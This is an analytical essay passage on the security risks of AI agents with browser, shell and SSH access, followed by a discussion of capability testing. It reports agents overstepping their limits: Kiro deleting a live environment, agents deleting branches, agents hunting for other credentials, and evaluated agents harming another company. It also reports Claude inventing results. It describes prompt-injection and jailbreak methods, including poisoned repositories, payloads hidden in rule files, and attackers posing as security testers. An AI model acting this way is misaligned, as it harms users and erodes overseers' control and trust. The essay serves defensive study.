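Elsewhere in the essay, natorion compares the connection to sharing a screen with a trusted colleague. The comparison is useful for deciding whom to let in, but it makes the access sound milder than it is. A colleague on a video call can usually only see the screen, while a connected agent can also click and read stored data that never appears there. The banner reads "Chrome is being controlled by automated test software", which is accurate but doesn't show the user what the agent is doing in another tab.

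### Profile separation and finer limits

Profile separation works even when nobody is watching the agent. A separate Chrome process with its own data folder has different cookies, history and encryption keys, so a confused agent can't use the browser connection to reach a bank session that exists only in the other profile. Google's server can also create separate "browser contexts" within one copy of Chrome, for example to test a chat application with two users at once. natorion, whose team built this feature, warns that the contexts are not a security boundary, because any connected client can reach all of them.

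A separate browser profile works as a safeguard only as long as it isn't signed in to valuable accounts, and it doesn't limit which public websites the agent visits. Google offers lists of allowed or blocked addresses for that, along with an option to hide sensitive parts of network messages and a way to stop the agent from running JavaScript. The user has to turn on each of these, but the server restricts by default which folders its file tools can use.

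A list of allowed addresses would help the developer with the dashboard. If the list contained only the staging site, the agent should be unable to open the bank's website, even in the signed-in browser. The customer's comment would still be on the permitted page, but the agent would have fewer places to send what it read. The server's "slim" mode may not be safer. It cuts the tools to three, but one of them runs scripts, so the agent can still do most of the same things, though less conveniently.

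Organizations can go further by disabling remote debugging altogether, using a policy setting included in Chromium's source code. This would suit an office where nobody builds websites. A company that runs hundreds of browser agent sessions overnight has a harder problem, because it needs remote debugging but has nobody there to click Allow or notice a banner. It has to rely on disposable profiles, restricted addresses and logs of what each agent did. As natorion observes, most teams that build browser agents are still concentrating on making them work, and many may not have those logs.

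## Command shells and SSH

A connected browser gives an agent access to the user's online accounts. An agent with a shell can reach most of the rest of the machine and can also start a browser.

The shell is the most general tool because its job is to start other programs. If a company gives an agent a shell and three tools that read files, search files and fetch the weather, the agent has no dedicated tool for deleting files or sending email, but the shell can start programs that do both. It can also start a compiler and build new programs. Because the shell can run anything the user's account can run, the other three tools are almost no guide to the agent's limits.

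### Lists of permitted commands

Making a shell safer by permitting only certain commands is harder than it looks, because many ordinary programs can start other programs. If a developer lets an agent run Python without asking for approval, the agent can do anything a Python program can do, including starting a shell.

Developers often grant this kind of permission. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had, by June 2026, written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow a whole programming language, which it considers much the same in practice. It is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule, so between about a quarter and a half of users had in effect approved everything. Some of them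 probably thought they had approved only one program.

Companies that make harnesses have responded by checking commands more closely. Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, splits a compound command into its parts and checks each one. It also asks for approval when the agent runs a trusted program with an option that could launch another program. If it can't analyze a command well enough, it blocks the command and asks the agent to rewrite it. Claude Code's automatic mode ignores permission rules that allow a whole programming language, but according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, any list of such rules will be incomplete.

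The checks can also have bugs. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Cursor, an AI code editor. Before version 2.3, commands built into the shell bypassed the list of permitted commands, even when the list was empty.

Vyskočil and colleagues conclude that command lists fail because nobody can write bulletproof rules. That seems right for an agent under an attacker's influence, but it is too harsh for everyday accidents, since a rule that makes the agent ask before deleting a folder will still prevent some accidental deletions.

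Removing the assistant's shell access also leaves some risk. Liu and colleagues report that attacks could still succeed without direct terminal access, because the assistant could put harmful code in files that the developer would later run. The developer would, however, have a chance to read the code before running it.

### What an SSH key adds

With SSH, an agent can run a shell on other machines. Developers often log in with a key pair instead of a password. The private key is in a file on the developer's laptop, and the public key is on every server the developer needs to reach. At login, the laptop signs a message with the private key and the server checks the signature with the public key. Nobody has to type anything, so an agent can log in as easily as a person.

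The SSH signature proves only that whoever is logging in can use the private key. It contains no information about why they are logging in. The server opens the same shell for a developer restarting a shop's website, an agent that has mistaken the live server for the test server, or a thief with a copy of the key.

SSH keys also increase the damage an error can do. If the developer's key opens the web server, the database server and the machine that holds the backups, an agent with a shell on the laptop can reach those three machines too. A bad command repeated on each could destroy the shop's data together with the backups. The backup machine may have its own keys for collecting files from other computers, which the developer may have forgotten about. If so, the agent can probably reach those computers as well.

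Agents sometimes search for credentials. In tests by Liu and colleagues, hijacked coding assistants searched the disk for SSH keys and cloud passwords. Agents can also do this without an attacker. Anthropic describes one that hit a login error partway through a task and began searching the machine for other credentials that might work. Anthropic objects that those credentials could have been meant for a different task, which a server cannot check.

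### A mistake: Amazon's December outage

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services let the AI agent Kiro make changes to a system that customers use. According to The Decoder, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption to the system lasted 13 hours.

The agent had broad access. Employees told the newspaper that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of their operator, with the same permissions. The engineers also made the changes without the second person's approval that the company would normally require. Hacker News' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* includes these details in an extract from the article.

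Amazon disputes the newspaper's account. In a public reply, it attributes the event to "misconfigured access controls" and says the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand. It says the event affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers inquired about it. The Standard reports that an AWS spokesperson called the event "brief" in a statement to Reuters. The Financial Times also described a second outage involving an AI tool. Amazon calls the claim that this second outage affected AWS "entirely false".

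The two explanations of the December outage are compatible. In its reply, Amazon does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment. The engineer had broader permissions than the company expected, and the agent could use them. A narrower role should have stopped the deletion no matter who attempted it, which supports Amazon's view. But neither side has shown whether an engineer with the same role would have chosen to delete the environment. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which is a sensible precaution under either explanation.

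Anthropic keeps an internal log of smaller mistakes of this kind. In one case, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code project. In another case, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague. Anthropic attributes these cases to agents being overeager.

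### Hijacking: the clean repository

In June 2026, Hall and Engelbrecht of 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security program, published *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, a demonstration in which a developer asks Claude Code to get a newly downloaded project running. The agent reads the project's setup notes, runs into an error and applies the fix the project recommends, which gives an outsider a working shell on the developer's machine. Hall and Engelbrecht stress that the project itself contains no malicious code. The harmful part comes from elsewhere on the internet during setup.

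The outsider's shell ran under the developer's account, with access to any passwords and keys stored in its environment. The outsider could also have used it to install an SSH key and return later.

Hall and Engelbrecht call this indirect prompt injection, and SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories* repeats the label. The label is debatable, as it is for Rehberger's bypass of automatic mode. The agent was following the project's own instructions to do what the user had asked, and its main error was to run a stranger's code. A human developer might have made the same error, since people often follow setup notes without reading the scripts they run.

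Hall and Engelbrecht describe a demonstration, not an attack on real victims, and they give no success rate. Their claim that no scanner would ever catch it seems too strong, because a company that monitors outgoing connections might notice a laptop contacting an unfamiliar server. A prompt that shows only a setup command's name gives the user very little to judge. Hall and Engelbrecht suggest that agents show what the command will run, including any scripts it calls and anything those scripts download.

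### Hijacking: the study of 314 payloads

In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how often hidden instructions led an AI coding assistant to run commands. They wrote 314 payloads, each a plain-language request for a harmful or suspicious action, based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods. They hid each payload in a coding rule file, which tells an assistant what style and conventions to follow. Developers often download these files from strangers. The researchers then gave the assistant an ordinary task, reorganizing some code, and recorded the commands it ran.

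The assistants were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, running on a rented cloud machine with permission to execute any command without asking. Across five software projects, Cursor's automatic choice of model ran the attacker's commands in 66.9% to 84.1% of tests. On one of those projects, Liu and colleagues also compared two models in both editors:

| Model | Success rate in Cursor | Success rate in GitHub Copilot |
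| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 41.1% |

Claude was harder to hijack than Gemini in Cursor but easier in Copilot, so a ranking based on one editor would have been wrong for the other. Each test ran only once, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but the difference for Gemini is large.

The 84% figure counts an attack as successful if the assistant ran at least part of the intended command. In a manual check, the assistant had carried out the whole action in 89.6% of the successes. Some of the actions were mild, such as listing details of the computer, and success rates were highest for gaining initial access (93.3%) and exploring the system (91.1%). Attempts to send data out succeeded 55.6% of the time. Success also depended heavily on wording. In a smaller test with 20 payloads, one way of rephrasing the request cut the number of successes to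 0 and another cut it to 1.

The biggest question is whether assistants should have to ask before running commands. Liu and colleagues assumed that the developer had turned approval off, and argued that doing so is common practice. Anthropic's figures for Claude Code give this claim some support, since a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones resist injection much better. In an outside test that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, attacks on its latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, even without automatic mode's protection. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic review turned on. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the comparison, and the test used web content and browser tools. Injection through a rule file is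 harder to resist, because a model can learn to treat instructions on a web page as suspicious but is supposed to follow those in a rule file.

The study also doesn't estimate how many poisoned files are in circulation. As a rough indication, Liu and colleagues cite a scan of 3,984 downloadable "skills" (instruction files for agents) that found critical security problems in 13.4% of them.

### Malware: the Nx compromise

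Nx is a tool for building and testing software, with about six million installs a week. According to *S1ngularity*, the maintainers' account by Strumpflohner, attackers used a stolen publishing token to release malicious versions on 26 August 2025, which stayed available for four hours. Installing one started a script that gathered secrets from the machine and published them on GitHub under the victim's account.

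The script also looked for coding agents on the machine and asked them to find more files worth stealing. Snyk, a security company, believes this was probably one of the first documented cases of malware using AI assistants in this way. The agents ran with approval prompts turned off and with the user's permissions, which the script already had, so they gave it no new access. They mainly saved the attackers from having to list in advance every place a useful file might be.

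The AI agents seem to have added little to the damage, though much of the coverage focused on them. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, reports that about half the victims had at least one of the agents installed. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and Gemini's default restriction to its working folder blocked almost a quarter of its attempts. In many other cases, the agents searched only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files. The AI step worked in under a quarter of cases and produced fewer than 100 valid secrets, while the attack as a whole leaked more than 2,000. Today's agents would probably search better, though they might also refuse more often.

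Attackers later used stolen GitHub tokens, which work much like keys, to make more than 6,700 private code repositories public. Wiz found that almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub had removed the repositories that exposed them. The attackers also stole SSH keys, according to Kaspersky's *Serious NX build compromise*, and removing the malware from a laptop does not cancel keys they have already copied.

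### An agent that mostly reads

Agents with access to live systems can also be useful. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for the Amazon team that runs Kiro's servers. When a model's responses began stalling at 2:33 one Sunday morning, the agent produced a diagnosis in 13 minutes and 35 seconds. The engineer on call read it and decided what to do. In another case, the agent matched each of a model's errors to its routing record and traced 96.5% of them to two groups of servers. That matching would have been slow work for a person at night.

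Somarouthu reports that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls are "safe, reversible" reads, and that the team can put checks on the rest. The agent's access to AWS accounts is read-only. This is good evidence that an agent can do a lot of valuable work with almost no power to change things, so a team probably loses little by withholding that power from a similar agent.

The percentage is much less useful for judging risk, because it doesn't account for the consequences of each call. If an investigation took 200 calls, about six would do something other than read, and a single deletion could do more harm than all the reads combined. The agent in the December outage may also have spent most of its time reading. An agent with full administrator rights could have the same share of reads as one that can't change anything.

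Reading isn't always safe or reversible either. In the Nx attack, the agents only searched for files, and the malware uploaded them. A triage agent that reads customer records passes them to the model it runs on, and a log could contain a prompt injection. The read-only accounts are therefore better evidence of safety than the 96.9%.

### Approval prompts

Asking the user before each command is the simplest safeguard, and it works if the user reads the commands. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, up from 93% in an earlier account. Most of the commands are probably fine, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people approve without reading. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which is more telling because it suggests that they push back when a question seems worth their time.

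Anthropic also ran a more direct test with 1,053 paid software testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command that could not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Automatic mode, in which a classifier reviews the commands, blocked 937 of the same 1,053. The figures imply that in 110 cases neither the tester nor the classifier would have stopped the command.

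The testers were working in someone else's environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so people may be more careful with their own servers. Anthropic was also arguing for its new default. Still, the gap is very large, and the decline over a session matches most people's experience of clicking through dialogs.

Approval prompts take up users' time even when they fail to prevent harm. Vyskočil and colleagues argue that approving every step removes most of the benefit of an agent, because the user has to keep watching, and that most developers will eventually choose "allow all". Anthropic says that business users who adopted automatic mode complete about 25% more code changes, although those users may have been more productive anyway.

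In tests of an earlier version of the classifier, Anthropic found that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses, it had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. A request to "clean up" some code, for example, doesn't clearly authorize erasing its history. Anthropic accepts that automatic mode is arguably a step backward for someone who reviews every command carefully, and it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems. Willison (2026) notes in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that in a few runs of Rehberger's bypass, automatic mode even prevented the agent from stopping the harmful program.

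### Sandboxes

A sandbox still helps when nobody reads the prompts. Vyskočil and colleagues favor letting the agent work without interruption in a container, a closed-off environment on the same computer. They treat the agent as untrusted and keep valuable secrets outside the container, including the key used to bill the agent's model use. The agent depends on this key, but it has to stay hidden from the agent.

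In the clean-repository demonstration, the setup script could still have run in a container without any keys, but it would have been much less dangerous because the outsider would have gained a shell with little to steal.

Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but a lot of work to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. An agent in a sealed container can fix a page's code, but it can't find out why the live server is returning errors. If the developer opens a connection to that server, the agent's mistakes can affect it too.

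A sandbox also doesn't protect people from harmful code that the agent writes if a developer later runs it elsewhere. Vyskočil and colleagues therefore still want people to review what agents produce.

### Short-lived and narrow credentials

Credentials can limit what an agent does even on a server it is allowed to enter. AWS recommends giving agents temporary credentials that grant only the permissions needed for one task and expire after 15 to 60 minutes. For an unusual operation, the agent can get extra access that ends when the operation does.

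Short credential lifetimes help most against theft. Many of the GitHub tokens leaked in the Nx attack still worked days later, when a credential that lasted an hour would have been useless. Strumpflohner reports that after the attack, the Nx team stopped using a stored token to publish its software and began requiring a person to approve each release. Expiry helps much less against an error or a hijacking in progress, because an agent can do a lot before even a short-lived credential expires. Kiro's triage agent finished a whole investigation in under 15 minutes.

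Narrow permissions help with both, but someone has to decide in advance what the task will need. That is easy for a nightly backup but hard for a fault nobody understands yet. The widely used OpenSSH software, for example, lets an administrator restrict a key to a single command. An agent with such a key could restart the shop's website but do nothing else on the server, not even read the error log to find out why the site had stopped. The administrator would have to add that permission or read the log themselves.

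## Threat models when ordinary tools can be used for attack

An administrator who decides what an SSH key may do has to guess who might misuse it and how. A threat model sets out that guess by listing the actor, the actor's means, the route to the target, the target itself and the harm that would follow. For an online shop, one entry might be a thief (actor) with a stolen laptop (means) who uses the SSH key saved on it (route) to reach the customer database (target) and sells the records (harm).

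Changing one part of a threat model can change the right defense. A passphrase on an SSH key would probably stop a laptop thief, but not an employee who knows the passphrase. "Shells are dangerous" is not a threat model because it names only a means of attack.

### Three actors with the same shell

An attacker can direct an agent to break into someone else's systems. An outsider can hijack an agent that belongs to another person. An agent can also exceed its instructions with no attacker involved. The same shell serves all three, but the rest of the threat model differs:

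| | Attacker directs an agent | Outsider hijacks an agent | Agent exceeds its instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Means | Any model and tools the attacker can get | Text or code that the agent will read or run | The access the agent already has |
| Route | From the attacker's machine, over the internet | Through a web page, file or software package | Through work on an ordinary task |
| Target | Whomever the attacker picks | The user's files, accounts and servers | Whatever the agent can reach |
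| Typical harm | Theft, spying or sabotage | The same, in the user's name | Deleted data or an outage |

Sandboxes, keys with narrow permissions and separate browser profiles mostly protect the agent's owner. They would have helped with the hijacked coding agents and with the Amazon outage. They do little to restrain an attacker who directs an agent, because the attacker can install any tool, grant every permission and turn off the approval prompts. The remaining protections are the model's refusals, the provider's power to ban the account, and the victim's defenses, including narrow permissions on the victim's own systems.

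Some cases combine these types. In the Nx attack, an outsider's malware sent instructions to coding agents that the victims had installed themselves. An attacker may also have to deceive an agent before it will cooperate.

Since a server's log may identify only the account, it may not show which of the three actors was responsible.

### Living off the land

Security specialists faced a version of this problem long before AI agents. NSA's *Combatting Cyber Threat Actors Perpetrating Living Off the Land Intrusions* (2024) explains that intruders are "living off the land" when they use software already on the victim's system instead of bringing malicious code. For example, an intruder in a hospital's network might use the hospital's own remote administration program, and a virus scanner would find nothing unfamiliar.

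The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the NSA, the FBI and foreign partners warned that Chinese state-sponsored hackers were using built-in administration tools to blend in with routine activity (CISA, 2023). CISA's fuller guidance, *Identifying and Mitigating Living Off the Land* (2024), explains why this is hard to detect. Administrators use the same programs every day, so the programs carry trusted digital signatures, and companies often let everyone run them. Default logs record too little to tell an intruder's work from an administrator's, and even good logs may contain only a few hostile actions among a vast number of normal ones. CISA's red teams, which test networks by attacking them with the owners' permission, often use these methods, and defenders rarely notice.

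CISA admits that no solution is foolproof, but its main advice is to establish what is normal for each user and look for departures from it. It also recommends keeping detailed logs where an intruder can't alter them and setting tighter limits on who can run administrative programs.

Agents probably make normal activity harder to define. CISA complains that automated systems, such as vulnerability scanners, perform so many privileged and suspicious-looking actions that they overwhelm analysts with log entries. A coding agent adds more entries, and an analyst could reasonably mistake its retries and credential searches for an intrusion.

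Agents could also make investigations easier, because a harness can record the user's request next to every command that followed it. Human administrators rarely record so clearly why they ran a command. The harness's records would help only if the company kept them and an intruder couldn't edit them, and they would be no help when the agent belongs to the attacker.

An installed agent can itself be part of the land, as the victims' coding agents were in the Nx attack.

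### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. In the ten days after detecting the operation, it banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organizations.

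Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The human operators picked the targets and approved the most serious steps, including which data to take. They got past Claude's safety training by saying they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses.

The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that professional security testers also use, and connected them to Claude through MCP servers. The attackers supplied the tools themselves, so this wasn't living off the land in the strict sense. But there was little unusual software to ban or withhold. Anthropic concludes that attackers' abilities come more and more from combining common tools and less from inventing new ones.

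The share of the work done by a person or an AI is a poor measure of who was in control. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours. The human operator worked for two to ten minutes, and in that time decided to break in.

Claude also overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, such as credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

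### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Many security researchers were unimpressed. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher quoted in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that let others look for the same attack. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, explains that without these indicators, other organizations couldn't tell whether they had been victims too. Beaumont also said that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf" and that ways to detect them already existed.

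Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but said nobody outside the company knew which tasks AI had accelerated and which ordinary software could have done. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American company's model, where someone was likely to notice them, and suggested that they wanted attention. Others questioned Anthropic's motives. Daniel Card called the report a "marketing stunt", according to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, telling a US senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him.

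Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied to some of this in CyberScoop, saying that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others but did not want to release them to the public. Klein also conceded that the operation's autonomy was limited, since people had built the framework that ran it, which was the hardest part, and reviewed Claude's output before it moved on. Klein estimated that the work would otherwise have taken about ten people. Anthropic's report gives no figure for the campaign's cost.

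The private sharing only partly addresses Beaumont's criticism, since a company outside those circles still couldn't check its own systems. The remarks about motive are a reason for caution but don't show that any figure is wrong. Easterly's question is the most damaging because, without a comparison to what the same hackers could have done with conventional automation, the figure of ten people is an informed guess by an interested party.

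Later events have made the general claim more plausible. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that the same way of working has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. People still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents took. This evidence also comes from Anthropic, which picked the cases because they were notable, so they are weak evidence about typical misuse.

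### What MITRE ATT&CK records and misses

Beaumont's point that the techniques were familiar is compatible with Anthropic's claim that the operation was new, because the new part was how an agent combined the techniques. The standard way of describing attacks captured this poorly.

MITRE, an American nonprofit research organization, maintains ATT&CK, the public catalog that Liu and colleagues used in their test of coding assistants. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes its three main levels. A tactic is the attacker's goal, such as getting credentials. A technique is a general way of achieving it, and a procedure is the specific form a technique took in a real attack. MITRE began the catalog in 2013 for attacks on Windows networks and has since extended it to other systems, including cloud services and phones. MITRE draws mainly on public incident reports and updates the catalog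 twice a year.

A catalog like this gives defenders a common vocabulary. A bank, for example, can check whether it would notice each technique. The catalog is also useful against living-off-the-land attacks because it lists attackers' behavior, which defenders can look for even when there is no malicious file.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) applied the catalog to 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. All 13,873 recorded actions fit into it. The median account used 16 techniques. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign used 30, about as many as dozens of accounts Anthropic rated medium risk and fewer than several it rated low risk, but Anthropic gave the group the maximum risk score of 100.

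Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to orchestration. The group had built a harness in which the agent chained the stages of an attack and decided what to do next, and ATT&CK had no entry for this. A list of techniques doesn't show how fast an attacker used them or how many people it took. Two operations could have identical lists even if one took a team a month and the other took one person a weekend. Defenders in the second case would have far less time between the first warning and the theft.

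The risk score is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic designed it and one of its three components is how much the model contributed to the harm. An attack in which Claude did most of the work was therefore bound to score highly on that component. The argument about orchestration also relies heavily on this one campaign.

Most of the accounts in the same data used Claude to prepare attacks, and 560 used it to write malware. Only 54 used it to move through a network after breaking in, and Guru and colleagues found fewer than 12 that used it with remote services such as SSH. These hands-on uses were rare overall but much more common among the highest-risk accounts, so at least in this group, the most worrying attackers were those who gave a model live access.

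About 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, but those that used only the chat window or only the programming interface had about the same risk scores. If tools raised the risk, Claude Code users should have scored higher. But the product an attacker signs up for is a poor guide to what the model ends up connected to, because a customer of the programming interface can build a harness with any tools, and a chat user can run the suggested commands by hand.

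The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that some of that rise may come from better detection.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the company was discussing changes to the catalog with MITRE by June 2026. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the version released on 13 October added techniques that involve AI and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure, so the criticism from June is partly out of date. New entries can show that an attacker used an agent, but defenders will probably still need a timeline to see how quickly the attack unfolded.

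### The 2026 spree

A much cheaper operation became public in October 2026. According to Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026), a Chinese-speaking hacker broke into websites belonging to more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and the engine manufacturer Cummins. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, had watched it happen. The hacker was using Cairn, an open-source platform for running AI agents, and had left it exposed on the internet.

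Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), which carries the same Reuters story, reports that the hacker used agents to attack online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan from 25 September. By mid-October, the agents had tried more than 1,200 sites. The instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours, and the agents did almost all of the work. They appeared to use a mix of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude Code.

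Fagerland estimated that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of tokens, the units by which AI companies charge for their models. That is roughly $50 per successful break-in, including the money spent on failed attempts, or about $4 for each site the agents tried. The estimate excludes the hacker's time and any other costs.

Reuters could not establish how much data, if any, the hacker took. Deere said it had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and SharkNinja said the affected site held only product support information. Cummins was investigating a report about a site that a supplier runs for it.

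The evidence here is better than for the 2025 campaign. An outside researcher watched the activity, and Reuters independently examined the records and identified the victims, several of whom acknowledged a breach. The main weakness is that Fagerland could find only hackers who had left their control software open to the internet. More careful criminals may use Cairn, or something like it, without anyone watching. Cairn's author told followers on X that the platform was not designed for hacking.

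According to Klein, building the framework was the hardest part of the 2025 operation, but a year later a lone hacker could download one. The people behind the 2025 campaign also approved each major step, while the 2026 hacker seems to have let the agents work unsupervised. This is a large change, though the two operations are hard to compare directly because a government agency is usually harder to break into than an online shop.

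Banning the hacker from Claude might not have stopped the attacks. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy that a ban can't block.

### Catastrophic harm or cheaper crime?

AI companies' official risk tiers define catastrophic harm differently, but it roughly means large numbers of deaths or the long failure of something many people depend on, such as a power grid. Neither case came close to harm on that scale.

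The 2026 spree mostly shows that ordinary crime has become easier to commit. The agents got into about 8% of the sites they tried, which is enough for a thief who doesn't care which sites those are. That success rate is much less useful to someone who wants to shut down a particular power station, because the station may well be among the other 92% and its control systems are likely to be better protected than an online shop. Even after breaking into a company's website, an attacker would need access to other systems, other knowledge and probably luck to cause physical damage.

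The spree is still somewhat relevant to catastrophic risk because it changes the actor and the means in the threat model. A small group that wanted to cause mass harm might once have failed for lack of skilled helpers. If agents can do much of that work for a few thousand dollars, defenders can no longer rely on that shortage. How much this matters depends on whether a lack of skilled labor was the main obstacle, which can't be determined from a hundred hacked websites.

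The 2025 campaign is more relevant to the choice of target. Its operators picked specific organizations, including government agencies and chemical manufacturers, and got into a few of them. But the harm was espionage, and stealing a chemical company's documents is very different from causing a leak at its plant.

State hackers already have a more direct way to cause severe harm. CISA reports that Chinese and Russian state-sponsored groups have used living off the land to gain lasting access to critical infrastructure, which could later be used for sabotage. They did this without AI agents. Governments already employ skilled hackers, so an agent probably adds less to their abilities than to a lone criminal's. But an agent might let them keep access to many more networks at once, which would matter in a war.

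The July 2026 incident had no malicious operator. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that agents under evaluation at OpenAI used a shared service for software files in ways its owners never intended and harmed another company.

A threat model built from a list of enemies will miss an agent that exceeds its instructions. The threat of prosecution won't deter the agent, and investigators can't predict its target by asking who would profit. If the agent can reach a utility's control systems, even through access it gains while working, the threat model should at least include catastrophic harm, whether or not anyone involved wants it.

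## What a capability score measures

A threat model has to estimate what an attacker can achieve. When the attacker uses an AI agent, that estimate usually comes from test scores, which companies and governments also use to judge whether a model is dangerous. Leaderboards list these scores under the model's name, but the scores depend on much more than the model.

### Capability and elicitation

A model's capability is what it can do when someone gives it suitable prompts, tools and computing power. Elicitation means finding those prompts and tools before measuring capability. If a tester asks a model to add up a column in a spreadsheet but provides no way to open the file, the model will fail even if it can do the arithmetic.

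Better elicitation can nearly double a score. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites work by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the problems in a software repair test with little elicitation and 62.2% with more.

One way to write an agent's score is S(M, H, T, B), where M is the model, H the harness, T the tools and B the budget of tokens, time and attempts. Changing any of the four can change the score.

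Some of the harness's effects are easy to overlook. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool call with a stray comma. A strict harness rejects the call and the test records a failure, while a more lenient one removes the comma and the agent continues. Harnesses also differ in what they delete when the record of a long task no longer fits in the prompt. An agent that found the right invoice number in its third step may fail at the sixtieth because the harness has deleted that earlier step.

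Careful testers state the token limit they used. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that the length of cybersecurity task leading models could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI gave this estimate for a limit of 2.5 million tokens. A higher limit might have produced a different trend.

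A score from a test without tools also reflects the test setup, not just the model. Allowing one prompt, no tools and one answer is a very restrictive choice of harness, tools and budget.

### Five models in three harnesses

Starace ran five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Each model attempted 53 easier questions and 86 harder ones three times in each harness. Starace registered the predictions publicly before collecting the data, which makes it harder to present a chance finding as a predicted one.

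In the ReAct harness, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The planner-actor-rater harness divides the work into three roles, and the rater checks the answer and can send it back. In the plan-first harness, the model writes a complete plan before it can use any tools, then carries it out.

The table shows the share of harder questions each model got right, calculated from Starace's counts. It leaves out runs with a technical fault that affected only Anthropic's models.

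| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Plan-first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

Opus gained 28 points from a change of harness, and a different model scored highest with each harness. Opus led with the planner-actor-rater harness, but if the faulty runs count as wrong answers, its score drops to 69.8%, behind both Gemini and GPT-5.5.

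In the abstract, Starace attributes the 28 points to "scaffold choice alone", which is a little misleading because the ReAct runs had a web browser tool, while the other two harnesses had web search and a text editor. As Starace acknowledges, comparisons with ReAct therefore mix the effects of the loop and the tools.

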